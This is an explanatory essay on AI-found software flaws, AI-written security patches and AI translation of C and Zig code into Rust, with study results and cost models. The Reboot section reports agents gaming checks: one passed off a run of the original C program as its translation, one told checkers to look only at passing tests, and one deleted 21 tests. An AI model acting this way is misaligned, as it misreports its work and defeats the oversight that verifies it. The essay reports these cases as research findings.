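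The security researcher Keith Hoodlet and his colleagues at the password manager company 1Password set out to measure the failures in a study called FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six real flaws, including ones in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. They varied the instructions and the working environment and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 6,480 attempts. They excluded 400 in which the model appeared to have searched for the official patch.

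The flaws had to be recent, because a model may have seen the fix for an old one in its training data. Hoodlet told the podcast host Josh Bressers that the team chose flaws less than two months old, with an average severity above 9 out of 10 (Bressers, 2026, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*).

A patch counted as a clean fix only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without opening a new one or wrongly changing what the program did. The team had expected more than 67 percent of the patches to pass, but only 26.0 percent did. Another 20.1 percent closed the flaw but changed the program's behavior, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. Leaving the flaw open was by far the most common failure. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that about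 4.5 percent of the patches added a new flaw, and that roughly half of those closed the old one.

Some patches stopped the known attack but left the underlying weakness in place. One of the six flaws let a user's text reach a part of the program that runs any expression it receives. Both models often just neutralized certain characters in the text. A proper fix would have replaced that part of the program with a restricted version, so that no text could do harm. 1Password found weaknesses of this kind in more than a third of the patches that had closed the flaw.

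The quality of the bug report also mattered. The models produced a clean patch 31 percent of the time when given carefully checked guidance about the cause and the right fix, but only 15 percent of the time when the guidance was wrong. Unchecked reports are therefore a concern, because an AI-written report that misidentifies the cause can mislead the next AI system as easily as it can mislead a person.

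These rates don't describe the average flaw, because the team deliberately chose flaws that needed changes in several places. A missing length check in one function should be much easier to fix. After publication, 1Password also acknowledged criticism that its cost limits and default tool settings may have held the models back.

A larger test found a higher success rate, with some of the same failures. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 11 AI agents to fix 213 flaws from 32 real C and C++ projects. To keep the agents from reciting fixes they had memorized, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the lines around them. On an existing benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches had closely resembled the ones human developers wrote.

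The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2 percent of the tasks. Its success rate fell to 81.7 percent when its patches also had to stop other inputs that exploited the same flaw, and to 59.2 percent when the program also had to handle harmless inputs correctly and pass its tests. Shen and colleagues read through patches that had passed every check and found that about 7 percent still left part of the cause in place. Of the 213 tasks, 67 were not solved by any agent.

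One of their examples, from an older benchmark, concerns mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and a later part of mruby crashed when it read an ordinary value as if it were a list. The human developers corrected the number, while the AI agent added a check where mruby crashed. The check stopped the reported crash, but similar commands still triggered the flaw, and in some cases the program would now silently use the wrong arguments.

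Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions running when the program crashed, so their test is also harder than average. But some failures were crude. In one task, an agent prevented an overflow by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

Using a better model helps more than spending more per task. With the same surrounding software, GPT-5 solved 42.3 percent of the tasks and the later GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2 percent. When Shen and colleagues raised the best agent's limit from $5 to $15 per task, its score rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent, and raising the limit to $25 brought no further gain.

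So the expensive part is telling good patches from bad ones. In the 1Password study, each attempt cost between $2 and $3 and one in four produced a clean fix, so a clean fix cost roughly $10, very little compared with an engineer's wages. But that price doesn't include finding out which of the four is clean. When 1Password asked Anthropic for advice, Anthropic recommended testing patches by running the code and keeping human experts as the final reviewers. If AI systems become reliable at checking patches, repair would become much cheaper. For now, each AI-written patch adds to the maintainer's reviewing work.

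### The people who receive the reports

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Over twelve months the project received slightly more than 400 vulnerability reports. Somebody had to read and answer all of them, and 43, about one in ten, led to a CVE.

A maintainer of the image component ImageMagick said that reading and understanding one security report used to take half an hour to an hour, before any work on a fix, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). If OpenSSL's messages take as long, 70 a month would fill one to two working weeks. OpenSSL has paid staff, but many projects have one or two volunteers who do this in the evening.

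Better AI bug-finders haven't reduced maintainers' work. The worthless reports that led curl to end its paid rewards have become much rarer, but a good report takes more work to handle than a bad one because the flaw has to be fixed.

AI might also take over some of a maintainer's other work. Syme's *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* describes a trial in which an AI agent helped maintain 13 open-source projects, many of them largely dormant. The median project closed issues eight times as fast as before. The trial covered general upkeep, so it is weak evidence about security patches. Syme found that the most important factor was how quickly the human maintainers made decisions, and most of the speedup was available only to projects where someone was available to approve the work.

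### Who is paying for the repairs

Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, tried doing the checking for the maintainers. In a pilot named after MDASH, a Microsoft model scanned six open-source projects, including ImageMagick and the networking component Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) write that this process reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports.

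By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, according to 商傳媒. Only 14 of those fixes had been released. Anthropic's dashboard counts only released fixes, so the comparable rates are 14 percent for the pilot and 12 percent for Anthropic. The pilot's other 41 fixes are finished and may well reach users soon, which makes them more valuable than reports no one has read.

The pilot was also fairly cheap, with human checking taking about two days per project. At that rate, the same team would need five or six years to cover the 680 projects to which Anthropic has sent reports. Ten such teams, or 70 people, would need little more than six months, which would be a small expense for the companies involved. Maintainers would still have to do their share of the work, and the pilot's six projects may be unusually responsive because they were well known and already belonged to a GitHub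 funding program. Still, the pilot suggests that money could buy a lot more checking than open source now gets.

Other efforts are larger but have produced fewer results. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five new industry coalitions within about two months in the summer of 2026. The Linux Foundation announced Akrites at the end of June, with partners that include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cisco. Akrites is meant to give open-source projects a shared team for handling security incidents and a standard process for private disclosure. Both would address the duplicate reports if researchers agree to send their findings to one place. At launch, Akrites was still a planned service and had not produced any fixes.

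The US government launched Gold Eagle in July. It is supposed to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and gets them patched, with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA taking part. The White House said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources, which suggests that it received no new money. In early September, Infosecurity Magazine still described the clearinghouse as a future project.

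Far more money has gone into services for paying customers. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for Lightwell, which repairs the specific versions of open-source components that large companies use. Its early adopters are mostly banks. Athena, run by the software company Chainguard, pools flaws that its members have found with AI. Chainguard said in July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 of them, though "processed" may not mean fixed.

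Direct support for open source is much smaller. AI and cloud companies gave $12.5 million to two Linux Foundation security programs, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, and Google promised maintainers access to CodeMender. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said at the time that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. In August Anthropic committed another $35 million to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The $35 million was in credits for using its models, so it can pay for scanning and draft patches but not for a maintainer's time.

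The money is also unevenly spread. According to Zorz, the Linux Foundation had an income of $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, had $2.4 million.

The services for paying customers are a problem if hardening is meant to protect everyone. Athena's members receive repaired versions of a component before the flaw becomes public, while everyone else waits for the upstream project to release a fix. Both Athena and Lightwell say they coordinate with the upstream projects, so the repairs should eventually reach other users. Until then, a hospital can remain exposed to a flaw that has already been fixed for a bank running the same code.

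## Do the flaws ever run out?

Even if maintainers caught up and fixed every flaw as soon as anyone reported it, attackers would still get in as long as they could keep finding new ones. A few years of determined work might fix all the flaws in a browser that has 500 left. But if it has 50,000, defenders could fix hundreds a year without making an attacker's search noticeably harder, because the attacker needs only one they missed.

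### How much searching would it take?

In the simplest model, every flaw in a program is equally hard to find, and a searcher needs M hours on average to find any particular one. The chance of missing it after T hours is about e^(−T/M), where e is roughly 2.718. So T hours of searching should find a fraction 1 − e^(−T/M) of all the flaws.

In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, put numbers to this. He supposed that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear. For simplicity, treat them all as flaws an attacker could use. The formula then gives:

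| Hours of searching | Share found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 990,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 368,000 |
| 5 billion | 99.3% | 6,700 |

Anderson imagined an attacker, Paddy, who can spend only 1,000 hours a year on testing and so finds about one bug a year. The defender, Brian, has 10 million hours a year. Under Anderson's assumptions, Brian would find about 10,000 bugs in the first year and have a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson mistakenly wrote 100,000 bugs and 10 percent. The correct figures strengthen his point that a defender with far more resources will probably still miss the attacker's bug.

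Anderson's conclusion that attack is simply easier than defense holds in the first row of the table but not in the last. After 5 billion hours of searching and fixing, Paddy would need about 150 years to find one of the 6,700 remaining flaws, and every further billion hours would make his search 2.7 times as long. Brian would have taken 500 years to do those 5 billion hours of work. If AI can do the equivalent in a year or two at a bearable price, defenders can reach a part of the curve that they could not reach in 2001.

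But attackers can buy AI too. A group that could pay for 10 million hours of searching would find about 67 of the same 6,700 flaws. Depleting the flaws would therefore shut out part-time attackers long before rich ones.

The model also overstates how well defenders will do, because it treats all flaws as equally hard to find. In reality, searchers find the easy ones first, and the rest take longer than the formula predicts.

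### Things may get worse before they get better

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a small model to examine who gains if AI helps both attackers and defenders search for flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use the flaws it found that the defender missed, which on average number A × (N − D) / N.

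If a program has 10 flaws and an attacker and a defender search equally hard, the number the attacker can use depends on how many each side finds. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, since the two have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker has 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

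The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that each extra hour is as productive as the last until the flaws run out, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the first two assumptions doesn't change the basic rise and fall. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. New flaws are a bigger problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to favor defense decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than new ones come in.

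The model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In open source, as of November 2026, maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In the model, D is the number of flaws that defenders have fixed. If attackers search faster but defenders don't fix flaws faster, the balance shifts toward the attackers, however many flaws the defenders have found.

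### Estimating the total from overlap

Telling whether a program is past the halfway point would require knowing how many flaws it has. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Say one team finds 40 flaws in a program, a second team working separately finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all the program's flaws, its 40 are 40 percent of the total, which must be about 100. In general, when the teams find n1 and n2 flaws and m are on both lists, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m.

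The estimate is too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws that every competent team finds, and 200 hard ones of which each team finds a tenth. Two teams will each find 40 flaws. They will share all 20 easy ones and, on average, two hard ones, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 22, or about 73, when the true total is 220. The estimate will be even worse if both teams use the same AI model, since they are likely to overlook the same flaws.

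The little evidence on overlap from before AI suggested that a great many flaws were left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call RAND's 2017 report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* the most sophisticated study of rediscovery up to then, and say it supports but doesn't prove the view that defenders seldom find flaws attackers have already found. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an older model, presented by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlapped by 9 percent in young software and 0.8 percent in mature software. If the second figure means that defenders had found 0.8 percent of the flaws attackers had found, the formula implies that mature software had over a hundred times as many flaws as defenders had found.

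AI seems to be increasing the overlap. Anthropic's public list of CVEs includes two in dnsmasq, a small networking program common in home routers, and OpenAI's Codex Security independently flagged the code behind both. Anthropic now says it sees more rediscovery as models improve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, this is one reason it is shortening the time maintainers get before it publishes a flaw. From January 2027, they will have 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90. Anthropic gives no rate of rediscovery, so the size of the increase is unclear.

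Much of the jump in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger probably reflects a clean-up of old entries rather than a sudden change in what the models were finding. There were almost no duplicates in early September, but by 2 November 2026 they made up nearly a quarter of the 7,349 entries. Anthropic explains that it had discovered many duplicates among the findings it had already reported, marked them, and lowered its totals. VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own findings. If somebody else already knew about the flaw, the ledger lists the entry as withdrawn, and there were only 419 withdrawals for all reasons.

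Even a real rise in self-duplication would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the models are running out of new flaws to find. It could also mean that one mistake causes crashes in several places, or that a second scan found the same flaw because nobody had fixed it yet.

### Does old software get safer?

If flaws run out, people should find fewer and fewer of them in a program whose code stays the same. Researchers have looked for this pattern since the early 2000s, with mixed results.

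The pessimistic result comes from Rescorla's 2005 paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He used a public database of flaws to follow four systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no clear decline in the discovery rate for any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the four years he examined, only 1999 showed a convincing decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, in a way he knew would exaggerate any decline, the curve implied that half of the flaws would be gone after nearly three years. He concluded from the data that the supply of flaws might not be shrinking at all.

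Rescorla argued that if flaws are so plentiful that an attacker would probably never have found the one a defender fixes, publishing the fix mainly helps attackers break into machines that haven't installed it. His argument gets weaker as rediscovery becomes more common, because leaving a flaw alone is no longer the safe choice when an attacker's AI is likely to find it within months.

A year later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* reached a more hopeful conclusion with better data. It traced 140 flaws through seven and a half years of source code for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, to find out when each flaw first appeared. Eighty-seven were already there when the study period began. Developers fixed 51 of those during the first six half-yearly releases and only 21 during the last six. The decline was statistically strong but slow, since the typical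 old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became more secure with age. Vulnerabilities in old Android code have declined similarly.

These later studies are better evidence than Rescorla's because they used the source code to work out when each flaw was introduced, instead of relying on version numbers in a database. But neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports can fall because flaws are scarcer or because researchers have lost interest, and they can hold steady even as flaws become scarcer if more people join the search.

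They also measured depletion with the tools of their time. In the formula, a better tool makes M smaller, so it can find flaws that were practically impossible to find before. A program that seems nearly free of flaws can therefore turn out to have many more when tools improve. Firefox had become more secure by the usual measures up to 2020, but in early 2026 Claude found nearly 300 more flaws in it within a few months. Some of those flaws were probably in the code all along.

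### Are the zero-days numbered?

Mozilla thinks the flaws can run out. In the post announcing the 271 Firefox fixes, it argues that browser makers never expected to remove every exploitable flaw, and aimed instead to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Automated tools could find some flaws, but others took an expert months of reading code. An attacker could pay for those months to find a single flaw, while a defender would have had to pay for experts to search the whole browser. If AI can find everything the expert can, the attacker loses that advantage, and the defender can find and fix the remaining flaws.

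Bruce Schneier, the security expert who had complained about Anthropic's secrecy, agreed. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the technology favors defenders as long as they can make patches and get them to users quickly.

Mozilla's statement that "The defects are finite" is true but not very informative, since Anderson's million bugs were finite too. Its more important claim is that there is no deeper layer of flaws that only a future model could find. Mozilla argues this because Firefox's programmers divide the code into modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, and because it had seen no flaw that a top human researcher couldn't have found. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Mozilla could only examine the flaws its model found, which would not include any that were too subtle for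 both the model and humans.

Mozilla adds a caveat in a footnote that if AI writes more and more of a program, the code may become too complicated for people to follow, and its flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla says it is essential to keep code understandable to people, especially in browsers and operating systems.

Testing the argument requires scanning Firefox at least as hard as before, with models at least as good, and checking whether later releases contain fewer and fewer fixes for old flaws. The April figures can't show such a decline because they come from what Mozilla described as an initial evaluation with a new model. The large number of flaws it found could be most of the old flaws in Firefox or a small part of them. A drop in later releases would also be weak evidence that flaws were running out if Mozilla had cut back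 its scanning.

Published flaws rose sharply across the industry after April. The research group Epoch AI counts CVEs from 21 large software makers and projects, including Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla, and leaves out less reliable sources. In June 2026 these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks better tools almost certainly account for some of the increase, but says more people may also have been looking for flaws.

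A jump like this would be expected at the start of a successful clean-up, but also if the supply of flaws were practically endless and the search had merely sped up. We can tell which is happening only later, by whether the count falls or stays high under steady searching. The June figure is good evidence that defenders had missed a great many serious flaws, but it doesn't yet show that they are running out.

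### New code brings new flaws

All of these models become less favorable when programmers keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 1,000 a year to some collection of software and defenders remove half of the existing stock each year. The stock never reaches zero but settles at 2,000, where defenders remove as many flaws each year as programmers add. If AI triples the amount of code they write and each line is as risky as before, the stock rises to 6,000 unless defenders speed up too. If the new code is also harder to understand, defenders may remove less than half of the stock each year, which is the danger described in Mozilla's footnote.

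New code was a steady source of flaws even when people wrote nearly all of it. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws were introduced after the study began. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, although the software as a whole was improving, largely through cleanup of existing code.

The 1Password study of AI-written security patches provides one measurement from 2026. At the rates it found, a project that accepted 100 of the patches without review would close nearly 50 flaws and open four or five. That success rate is poor, but the total would still fall, so the clean-up itself probably won't create flaws as fast as it removes them. However, a patch is a small change made specifically to fix a security flaw. The study offers little evidence about whole programs that someone asks an AI to write in an afternoon and perhaps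 never reads.

Defenders have an advantage with new code because they can check it before they release it. New code is also easier to search, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed when it pointed systems at recent changes. A company that scans every change before release could greatly reduce the number of new flaws it adds, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Projects with nobody to read the results are the least likely to do this.

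So software as a whole is unlikely to run out of flaws. This is more plausible for a single program that changes slowly and has a well-funded team. A browser like Firefox has the team, but it changes too quickly. For most other software, the realistic hope is fewer flaws, with the remaining ones harder to find.

### Making less code reachable

Anderson saw some ways around the problem he described. A single change might remove a whole class of flaws, as when a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) prevents a common type of memory error. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of a system so small that they could find all the flaws in it. He doubted that software companies would choose the second option, because a small core makes work harder for the developers who build on it, and companies need those developers.

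A less drastic option is to keep the code but let fewer outsiders reach it. If outsiders can no longer send data to some part of a program, they can't use the flaws in that part, including any that nobody has found. If Log4j's lookup feature had been off by default, most of the machines that used Log4j would have been safe from Log4Shell, even before anyone knew about the flaw.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much code could be closed off in this way. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 large open-source projects totaling more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 settings, of which 3,842 affected security. It then looked for three problems: features that are on by default though most users don't need them, settings that weaken security when combined, and complicated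 code that runs before the program has checked who is asking. It reported nearly 500 issues.

Eleven of the projects are meant to serve only people who have logged in, and Claude found code in each that should have required a login but didn't. One project had contained a bad combination of two settings for 21 years. The first setting required each client to prove its identity with a certificate. The second was supposed to delay that check but turned it off, and the program accepted both without a warning. A search for memory errors would not have found this, because each setting did something the programmers had allowed.

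The clearest result came from OpenSSH, which administrators use to control machines remotely. It included 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new kind of digital signature. The feature was off by default, but OpenSSH processed incoming data before checking whether it was on, so a stranger could send data to code that almost nobody was using. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH's developers moved the check first in version 10.6. According to TechRadar, clients that haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20 percent of the code.

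If flaws were evenly spread, putting a fifth of the reachable code out of reach would remove a fifth of the usable flaws. By Anderson's numbers, finding and fixing that many one at a time would take about 220 million hours of searching. Flaws are not evenly spread, and 4,500 lines of experimental code may well contain more than their share. The benefit also doesn't depend on Mozilla being right. Closing off code helps whether its flaws are few or endless, and whether or not the next generation of AI can find them.

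The method doesn't help against every attacker, since one with a stolen password can log in and reach all the remaining code. Turning off a feature by default also breaks things for the people who relied on it, so maintainers have to decide which users to inconvenience. Anthropic plans to add the method to OSS Scanner, where it will test proposed changes against the program's existing behavior and leave the disruptive ones for people to decide. That gives the same maintainers more decisions to make, though one such decision can be worth many patches.

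## Can AI move old code into memory-safe languages?

Turning off a feature removes all its flaws, including those nobody has found, but this only works if people can do without the feature. If the code has to keep running, rewriting it in a memory-safe language still rules out one large class of mistakes, however well hidden. Engineers have known this for decades but have mostly not done it because rewriting working code is slow, expensive and risky, though AI may have made it less expensive.

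### Two memory errors, and how Rust stops them

The picture program that copies a caption without checking its length might contain these two lines of C:

```c
char caption[100];
memcpy(caption, file_data, stated_length);
```

The first line reserves room for 100 characters, and the second copies the number specified in the file. If that number is 300, the program writes the last 200 characters past the end of the reserved space, which programmers call a buffer overflow.

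The other common error is a use-after-free:

```c
char *title = malloc(100);    /* reserve 100 bytes */
free(title);                  /* give them back */
strcpy(title, new_title);     /* write to them anyway */
```

By the third line, another part of the program may be using those 100 bytes, perhaps to record which function to run next. An attacker who controls the new title could then choose the function. In a real program these lines may be in different files, which makes the mistake hard to see.

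Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level work as C. In Rust, a list carries its length with it, and the program checks that length whenever it uses the list:

```rust
caption[..stated_length].copy_from_slice(&file_data[..stated_length]);
```

If the stated length is 300, the program halts before it copies anything. An attacker can still crash the program this way but can't take it over.

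Rust prevents use-after-free through ownership. Every piece of memory has one owner, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow it, but the compiler checks that no loan outlasts the owner. The Rust version of the title code doesn't compile:

```rust
let mut title = String::from("Holiday");
drop(title);                  // gives the memory back
title.push_str(" photos");    // compiler error
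```

The programmer has to fix the mistake before there is a program to attack.

Some code can't follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library, so Rust has the keyword `unsafe`. Inside an unsafe block, a programmer can use raw pointers, which are memory addresses with no owner or length attached. The compiler can't check how they are used, so memory errors become possible again, but reviewers can search for the keyword to find the code where these errors could start.

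C code uses raw pointers and doesn't have to record which part of the program owns a piece of memory or how long that memory must last, so a translator that goes line by line has little choice but to produce unsafe Rust. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) tested C2Rust, a rule-based translator, on six C programs. C2Rust turned the 23,271 lines of pocketpy, a small version of Python, into 97,354 lines of Rust with 7,701 raw pointers. The result passed all the tests, but it probably had most of the same memory flaws as the original. Removing them requires a translator that works out this ownership and reorganizes the program to match.

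### The Great Refactor and TRACTOR

The largest proposed translation effort is *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It calls for rewriting 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030 for $100 million, or a dollar a line. The US government would pay most of the cost. A temporary non-profit would pick widely used libraries with little money for security, starting with areas that have had severe flaws, such as reading files and handling network connections. It would also help maintainers switch to the new versions.

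DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, also funds TRACTOR ("Translating All C To Rust"), a research program to build better translators using both AI and older methods. The Great Refactor would do little research of its own, because IFP expects general progress in AI to solve most of the technical problems.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, and that attackers exploit one flaw in 200 at an average cost of $4.8 million. On those numbers, each flaw costs $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion means removing about 74,000 memory flaws, or roughly 0.75 per thousand lines. That density is believable for some code. Google (2022) reported that many of the C and C++ components in Android, its phone operating system, had historically contained more than one vulnerability per thousand lines. But IFP's estimate will be too high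 if developers have already fixed most of the flaws in old code.

### How a translator works

Most AI translators split the program into pieces, then translate each piece, compile it, compare its behavior with the original, and repair any differences.

Many systems translate a program one function at a time, but a single function can't run on its own, so it is hard to test. Wang and colleagues built a system called Reboot that splits programs by feature instead, and tried it on interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Reboot first strips features out of the C version. It reduced mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, until mujs could do little more than print "hello". It then translated that version into Rust and restored the features one at a time, so that it had a complete program to test at every stage.

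An AI agent writes the Rust and can reorganize the code. For example, mujs tracked certain memory in order to free it after an error. Rust frees memory automatically, so the translation left that bookkeeping out. The compiler then lists every place where the new code breaks Rust's rules, and the agent fixes each one. Next, Reboot runs the program's tests on the translation and reports any failures to the agent.

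The agents sometimes cheat. In a trial without the splitting step, one agent had its "translation" run the original C program. After Wang and colleagues started over, the agent in charge gave up on the full task and told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. In another run, a checking agent deleted 21 tests. Reboot limits this by having other agents check the work and making them follow a fixed procedure, but people still had to step in one to eleven times per program, for about five minutes each time.

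### Safe code that behaves differently

All six of Reboot's translations compiled without unsafe code and passed every test the system had used. Wang and colleagues had also prepared tests that Reboot had no access to, and confirmed the correct answers by running those tests on the original C programs.

| Program | Lines of C | Cost | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,332 | $714 | 79% |
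| gnu-bc | 7,525 | $463 | 79% |
| wren | 8,325 | $950 | 92% |
| picoc | 8,486 | $971 | 70% |
| mujs | 17,090 | $958 | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | $1,782 | 62% |

The translations cost only 6 to 11 cents a line, but none could replace the original without users noticing a difference. On a much larger official test suite for JavaScript, the Rust version of mujs passed 84 percent of the tests that the C version passed. Most of the translations were also slower, typically taking 28 to 51 percent longer per test. Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

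The security results were much stronger. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated it into Rust, and tried the original attacks. Fourteen vulnerabilities were gone. Four could no longer corrupt memory but still caused a crash or similar failure. The last two, in which an attacker makes the program call itself until it runs out of space, survived because Rust doesn't prevent that.

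### Half a million lines in 11 days

The largest published AI translation is of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that has over 22 million downloads a month. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's developers ran fuzzers around the clock and tested every change for memory errors, but crashes and memory leaks kept appearing.

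*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. At normal prices the work would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it by hand, and that in practice nobody would have done it. He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and gave him a model it hadn't released yet.

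He began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust. Claude turned this into a written guide, then went through Bun's data structures to work out how long each piece of memory had to last. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel through all 1,448 files. Other copies reviewed every change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the program freed memory a C library was still using, a mistake the compiler had accepted.

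None of the Rust code compiled at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Claude fixed roughly 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. Getting the tests to pass took several more days. On Linux, Bun has about 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on the Rust version unchanged. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, considers this crucial to the port's success.

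By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, an assertion (a line that checks something the programmer expects to be true) runs in every version of the program. Claude used a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler leaves out of the version users get. One of Bun's assertions also added a file to a list, so the program worked for developers who were debugging but never added the file for users.

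In another case, Claude left the placeholder 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. Those projects then hit an old indexing mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of the list and corrupted memory, but Rust's check halted the program first.

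Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security issues that Bun patched in the week it switched to Rust, presumably some old and some new. The first stable Rust release followed in August. In September, Bun fixed two more regressions, at least one of which came from an ordinary update the day before.

Bun is not yet fully memory-safe. As of July, about 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks were a single line dealing with C or C++. Bun also relies on large C and C++ components, including the database SQLite. Prisma, which runs the new version in its hosting service, found it more reliable than the old one but cautioned that the unsafe code still needs auditing.

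At Bun's rate, using models to translate 100 million lines would cost about $31 million. IFP's budget leaves about $30 million for everything except expert staff, so a dollar a line looks realistic for the translation itself. But the translation would also introduce about 3,500 regressions if every port went as well as Bun's, and most would probably go worse because few projects have a million checks and an engineer who knows the original code thoroughly. IFP wants libraries that are short of maintainers but have enough tests to check a translation, and libraries short of maintainers often lack those tests. Wang and colleagues had to write extra tests for some of their programs before starting.

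### Android got safer without a mass rewrite

Google has taken a slower route with Android, writing more and more of the new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities dropped from 76 to 24 percent over the same period, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20 percent in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, so the drop in share isn't merely due to an increase in other flaws.

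Google (2025) says its Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. In a Hacker News discussion of the announcement, *Rust in Android*, a commenter gives the underlying figures as one potential flaw in 5 million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The true rate for Rust could be several times higher, because one flaw is too few to estimate it precisely. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it, but neither problem comes close to explaining a gap this large.

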